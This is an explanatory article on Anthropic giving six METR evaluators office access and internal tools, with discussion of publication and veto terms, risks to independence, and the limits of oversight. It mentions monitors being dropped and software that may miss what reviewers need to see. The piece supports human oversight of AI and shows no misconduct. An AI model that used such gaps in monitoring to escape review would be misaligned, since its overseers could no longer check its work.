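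The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. The company can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

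The arrangement deliberately gives evaluators desks and everyday contact with staff, because documents and test results aren't enough. An evaluator who has lunch with engineers might hear that a test kept failing before it passed, or that a team stopped using a monitor because it was slow. These details may not be in any document, and an outsider wouldn't know to ask about them. The nuclear operators who walked through their plant were looking for the same kind of context.

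But the evaluators also received more data and better tools, so any improvement in their findings could come from those rather than from working in the office. The arrangement is too new to show whether they find more problems than they would from outside. Anthropic could find out by giving a second team the same records and tools but no office, then comparing the problems each team finds. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests are useful here because people who have never met Anthropic's staff can rerun them.

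Everyday contact can also make evaluators less independent. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this kind of access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, had too few staff, and held no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Sharing an office with Anthropic will probably strengthen such ties. Replacing the evaluators regularly would weaken the ties, but each new team would have to learn the context from scratch.

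The publication terms announced in October partly address this criticism, since METR can embarrass Anthropic even if it can't give orders. But the terms don't give METR the legal powers of a bank regulator, and six people still can't review everything a large company's agents do. They will probably need software to choose what they look at. Talking to the engineers may then be most valuable for learning what that software tends to miss.
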